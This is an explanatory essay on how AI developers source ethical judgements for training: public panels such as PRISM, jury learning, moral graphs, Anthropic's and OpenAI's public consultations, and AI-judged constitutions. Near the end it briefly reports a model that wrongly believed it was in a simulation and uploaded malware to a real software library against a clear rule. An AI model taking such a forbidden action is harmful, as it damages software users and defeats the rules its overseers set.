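Developers can use repeated questions and interviews to learn why hired raters disagree, but only among the people a vendor recruited. A developer that doubts its vendor's pool could ask a sample of the public ethical questions instead. It could also write down its principles and have a language model judge answers against them, which is the usual form of AI feedback.

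### Sampling the public

PRISM, the dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers on a slider, was an early attempt to do this across many countries. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Their British and American samples, of at least 300 people each, roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They set quotas for 33 other countries so that Europe and North America wouldn't dominate. Everyone had to know English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

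The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations, including two about their own values and two about something controversial in their community. Where the participants came from affected how the 21 models ranked. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower among people from Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher among people from Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since rankings by random groups of 100 people also varied.

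Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a few participants choose one model for everyone. They drew many random groups, took the model each group rated highest, and checked how well it suited other people. Groups of 10 or 20 made poor choices more often than groups of 100. In the American sample, 100 men chose worse for the population than a representative 100 did. A group of 100 white people chose better for Americans on average, but worse for Americans who weren't white.

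When Americans compared up to four models, even the most popular one was their favourite only 45% of the time. These tests used finished models, so they don't show how a model trained on each group's ratings would behave.

### The answers a panel gets to see

Like hired raters, a panel can only choose among the answers it sees. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like the chatbot to draw on the user's faith, and others would prefer secular comfort, but the model may offer only one kind.

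To see how often this happens, the researchers had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. For most prompts, the researchers prepared two answers at opposite ends of one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as traditional and secular, and a balanced one between them. The fourth answer was a Llama model's ordinary answer. They also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to place those answers on the same axes.

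People's preferences varied widely around the balanced answers in every country. The models' English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and by the researchers' measure they matched only 41% of people's preferences. Some of the variation among people is noise, because a person's score on one axis rests on about seven choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of people who clicked at random would score below 0.3 or above 0.7. But noise doesn't explain why the models lean to one side when people on average don't.

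When one model wrote four answers in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked it for four answers "that represent diverse values", this rose to 60%. Standard training methods then learned preferences for any of the four kinds of values much better. Answers from one model prompted this way were more useful than ordinary answers from all 21 models. Meta, where most of the researchers worked, used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries.

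### Choosing the jury

A developer who recruits a panel must still decide how much influence each group should have. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that requires the developer to make this choice openly. A model is trained on ratings from people whose backgrounds the developer knows, and it learns to predict how each of them would rate something new. The developer then allocates the seats on an imaginary jury, for example six to people who care for a parent and six to people who have emigrated. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters, predicts each juror's verdict and averages the verdicts within each jury. The result is the median of those averages.

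How jury seats are divided between groups A and B can decide the outcome, just as their shares of a hired pool can. If each group has six seats, moving one seat from A to B lowers support for taking the job abroad from 55% to 49%, so the jury favours staying.

The jurors never see the new question, so the verdict is only as accurate as the predictions of their responses. These predictions should be most accurate for people who have already rated many similar items. They are likely to be least accurate for a group with few raters in the data, which is often the group the developer wanted to include.

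### Asking which value is wiser

Ratings and juries both count what people prefer now. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes asking people instead which of two values is wiser in a particular situation. Participants first describe the values they would want a model to act on, and each value goes on a card. Other participants then judge whether one card is wiser than another in a given context. Each judgement that one is wiser links the two cards, and the links together form a "moral graph".

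This can produce a different result from a vote, because a minority's value can win if other people come to see it as an improvement on their own. Suppose 70 of 100 people think the user who has a job offer abroad should obey their parents, and 30 think the user should care for them without giving up their own life. Obedience would win a vote. But if 40 of the 70 read both cards and decide that the second is wiser, and nobody moves the other way, the second value wins in the graph by 70 to 30.

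The word "wiser" is the weak point because people may choose whichever card sounds more educated or modern, and groups with different ideas of wisdom may draw their links in opposite directions. The developer would then know how the groups disagree but not how to resolve the disagreement.

### What have developers changed after asking the public?

Anthropic ran its first large public consultation, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023. Its staff had written the constitution, or list of principles, that its models learned from, and the company acknowledged that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing the values. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers selected proposals by their votes, grouped them, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on them.

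For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), members of the public supplied the material, but four researchers turned it into a constitution, according to the paper's list of contributions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and that the process is a kind of majority rule. The effect on Anthropic's products was modest. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this work.

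In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI ran a similar exercise to test its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, who hadn't read the Model Spec, ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

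OpenAI proposed changes based on the disagreements, then reviewed them internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the old and new wording of one change that passed. The Spec already allowed political persuasion aimed at a broad audience, and the new wording adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. Many participants also wanted the models to write political messages tailored to particular people, and to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither proposal at the time, citing the danger of mass political targeting and the need for better safeguards. The version OpenAI (2025) published that October contains the new political wording and still restricts erotica.

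So the public could clarify a rule, but OpenAI kept the power to refuse a larger change. It had a reasonable argument for doing so, because participants judged each answer in isolation and had no reason to think about what happens when a million people can request tailored propaganda. But the company didn't put that argument to the participants to see whether they would change their minds, and it didn't ask them to approve its final proposals.

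A follow-up looked at participants' reasons. In the same study, people had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned these ratings into two sets of criteria. The full set keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. In the full set, the weight of a criterion is:

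average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

One person's view can still count, because a criterion that only one person wrote and rated +10 has a weight of 10, the same as one that 16 people rated +5 on average. The core set keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are supposed to be compatible, and the researchers say it often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

Even those four can conflict. In one prompt, a parent asked for help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core criteria required the model to stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which a parent with traditional religious beliefs would be unlikely to consider neutral.

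The scores capture a group's average view better than any one member's. In a test with new answers, they matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons and an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues offer the data mainly for research and diagnosing models' behaviour.

Newer panels give people more time to think. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* announced a forum on AI agents in which participants learn about the options and trade-offs before giving their views. The forum used nationally representative samples in the United States and India, and outside organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, according to Stanford FSI. The briefing addresses OpenAI's objection that people judged answers without context. But a Meta executive said only that such forums help to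 inform the company's work, so the panels supply evidence, in Coyne's terms, without having any authority.

### How a model judges answers against principles

AI feedback replaces the rater in the second step of RLHF. The developer's model writes two answers to the job-abroad question. A judge model then picks the answer that better fits a written principle, such as respecting the user's right to make their own choices. These judgements form preference pairs, and the rest of the training can proceed as before.

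Constitutional AI also uses principles at an earlier stage, in which the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answer. According to *C3AI*, previous research found that a few general principles about the good of humanity made models relatively harmless, but that specific principles gave more control over details.

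A judge model can also report a probability, but it reflects one model's uncertainty about which answer fits the principle rather than disagreement among raters. A judge that gives "take the job" a probability of 0.69 produces the same score gap, +0.80, as a group of raters in which 69% prefer taking the job and 31% disagree. After training, nobody can tell from the gap whether any person objected.

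### How far has AI feedback replaced human raters?

AI feedback is now a central part of how Anthropic trains Claude's values. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution, which it calls the final authority on how Claude should behave and uses at several stages of training. Claude models use it to write example conversations and rank possible answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the model revises its own answers by these principles "rather than relying solely on human feedback". That wording doesn't rule out human raters, and Anthropic's documents for Claude 4 still mentioned workers on data platforms.

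OpenAI's documents are less specific. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as written mainly for people and says that different kinds of behaviour need different training methods. OpenAI had a model rank answers in its public exercise to find gaps in the Spec, which doesn't show that the company trains on such rankings. Neither company says what share of its ethical judgements comes from people. From these documents, we can conclude only that models now do much of the work of applying principles at one leading laboratory, and that human feedback is still in use.

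Other companies had disclosed even less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (November 2025) found no detailed specification for models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Microsoft published a code of conduct for its models in September 2026.

### Whose judgement does an AI judge apply?

The most visible influence comes from the people who write the principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people from Anthropic, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed the text, including two Harvard law teachers, a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). At OpenAI, dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec, any employee can propose a change, and staff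 from several departments approve the final text.

Whoever applies a principle still has to interpret it, though. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion, which different readers could apply in very different ways. In the job-abroad case, a principle about respecting users' choices could lead one judge to favour the answer that encourages independence and another to favour the answer that takes the user's sense of duty seriously.

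An AI judge interprets written principles using what it learned in earlier training. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama favoured freedom and those built on Gemma favoured love, even when they were trained on identical preference pairs. An AI judge built on either could interpret the same principle with a similar bias. OpenAI warns that it had already trained its ranking model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. The 80% agreement between that model and the public may therefore partly reflect what previous raters liked. A developer that replaces its raters with such a judge keeps their influence but can no longer ask them to explain their ratings.

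Asking the same judge more often doesn't help much either. By the earlier formula for raters who share working conditions, 1,000 judgements with a correlation of 0.9 contain about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. A developer would learn more by giving the same principles to judges built on different pretrained models. Where those judges disagree, the written principle hasn't settled the question, and people need to review that question themselves.

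Principles also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models followed their developers' written rules, with each developer's own model as the judge. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84%. Harvard Gazette describes a failure by a newer model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library, despite a clear rule against this.

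### Cost and hard cases

Public panels can rate short answers for far less than the price of a typical data contract. PRISM participants were paid £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so 1,500 people cost £15,750, or about 23 pence for each of the 68,371 answers they scored. At that rate, 300,000 ratings would cost about £69,000 before platform fees. But PRISM limited answers to about 50 words, and longer answers or group discussion would cost several times more.

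Another advantage of an AI judge is that it can re-rate every answer if a developer rewrites a principle, whereas a panel would have to reconvene. OpenAI needed hundreds of thousands of rankings to test its proposed rules, too many for the staff who understood the rules' intended meaning to produce.

AI judges can also read material that would harm people, such as the descriptions of abuse that Sama's workers labelled. But they can miss what isn't explicit. When OpenAI compared two ways of turning participants' comments into rules, a human researcher saw in one conversation that people would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, while the automated method missed this. Models have also had little success standing in for raters from other cultures.

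Panels see far fewer cases, and the organiser usually chooses which ones. PRISM's participants brought their own questions, which makes unexpected cases more likely. Paid panels still have many of the same problems as hired raters, since their members often come from the same platforms. PRISM paid participants less than £10.42 an hour, Britain's minimum wage for most adults at the time. Its researchers also had to discourage participants from letting a chatbot write their responses.

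### Legitimacy and uniform values

Under Coyne's conditions for authority, hired raters have little claim to decide for the public, and a representative panel has a claim only if the developer must follow its decisions. AI judges have no claim of their own, so their legitimacy depends entirely on who wrote their principles and who can change them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* defends written principles because the public can read and debate them, unlike the opaque choices of crowdworkers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that a thorough constitution can discourage debate because it seems to resolve questions that democratic institutions should decide. Publishing principles makes objections easier to formulate but doesn't oblige a company to act on them, and Anthropic makes the final decision itself.

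Any of the three methods can produce a single set of values for everyone. Hired raters at least differ between companies, but if many developers use similar AI judges, their models could converge even without a common policy. The 21 models Zhang and colleagues studied already gave similar answers. A public panel can also lead to one set of values if the developer averages its views into a single default. OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults based on different value systems, though someone would still have to decide which systems qualify.

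Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving a public panel power over how companies train their models. A representative council of 100 randomly selected Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions. Some federal contracts would require companies to train their models on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but they couldn't win those contracts, so the council's influence wouldn't depend on their goodwill. The council could choose only from constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations and petitioners with at least 100,000 signatures. A council this small might also choose different constitutions if different people were drawn, since random groups of 100 in PRISM varied in which model they preferred.
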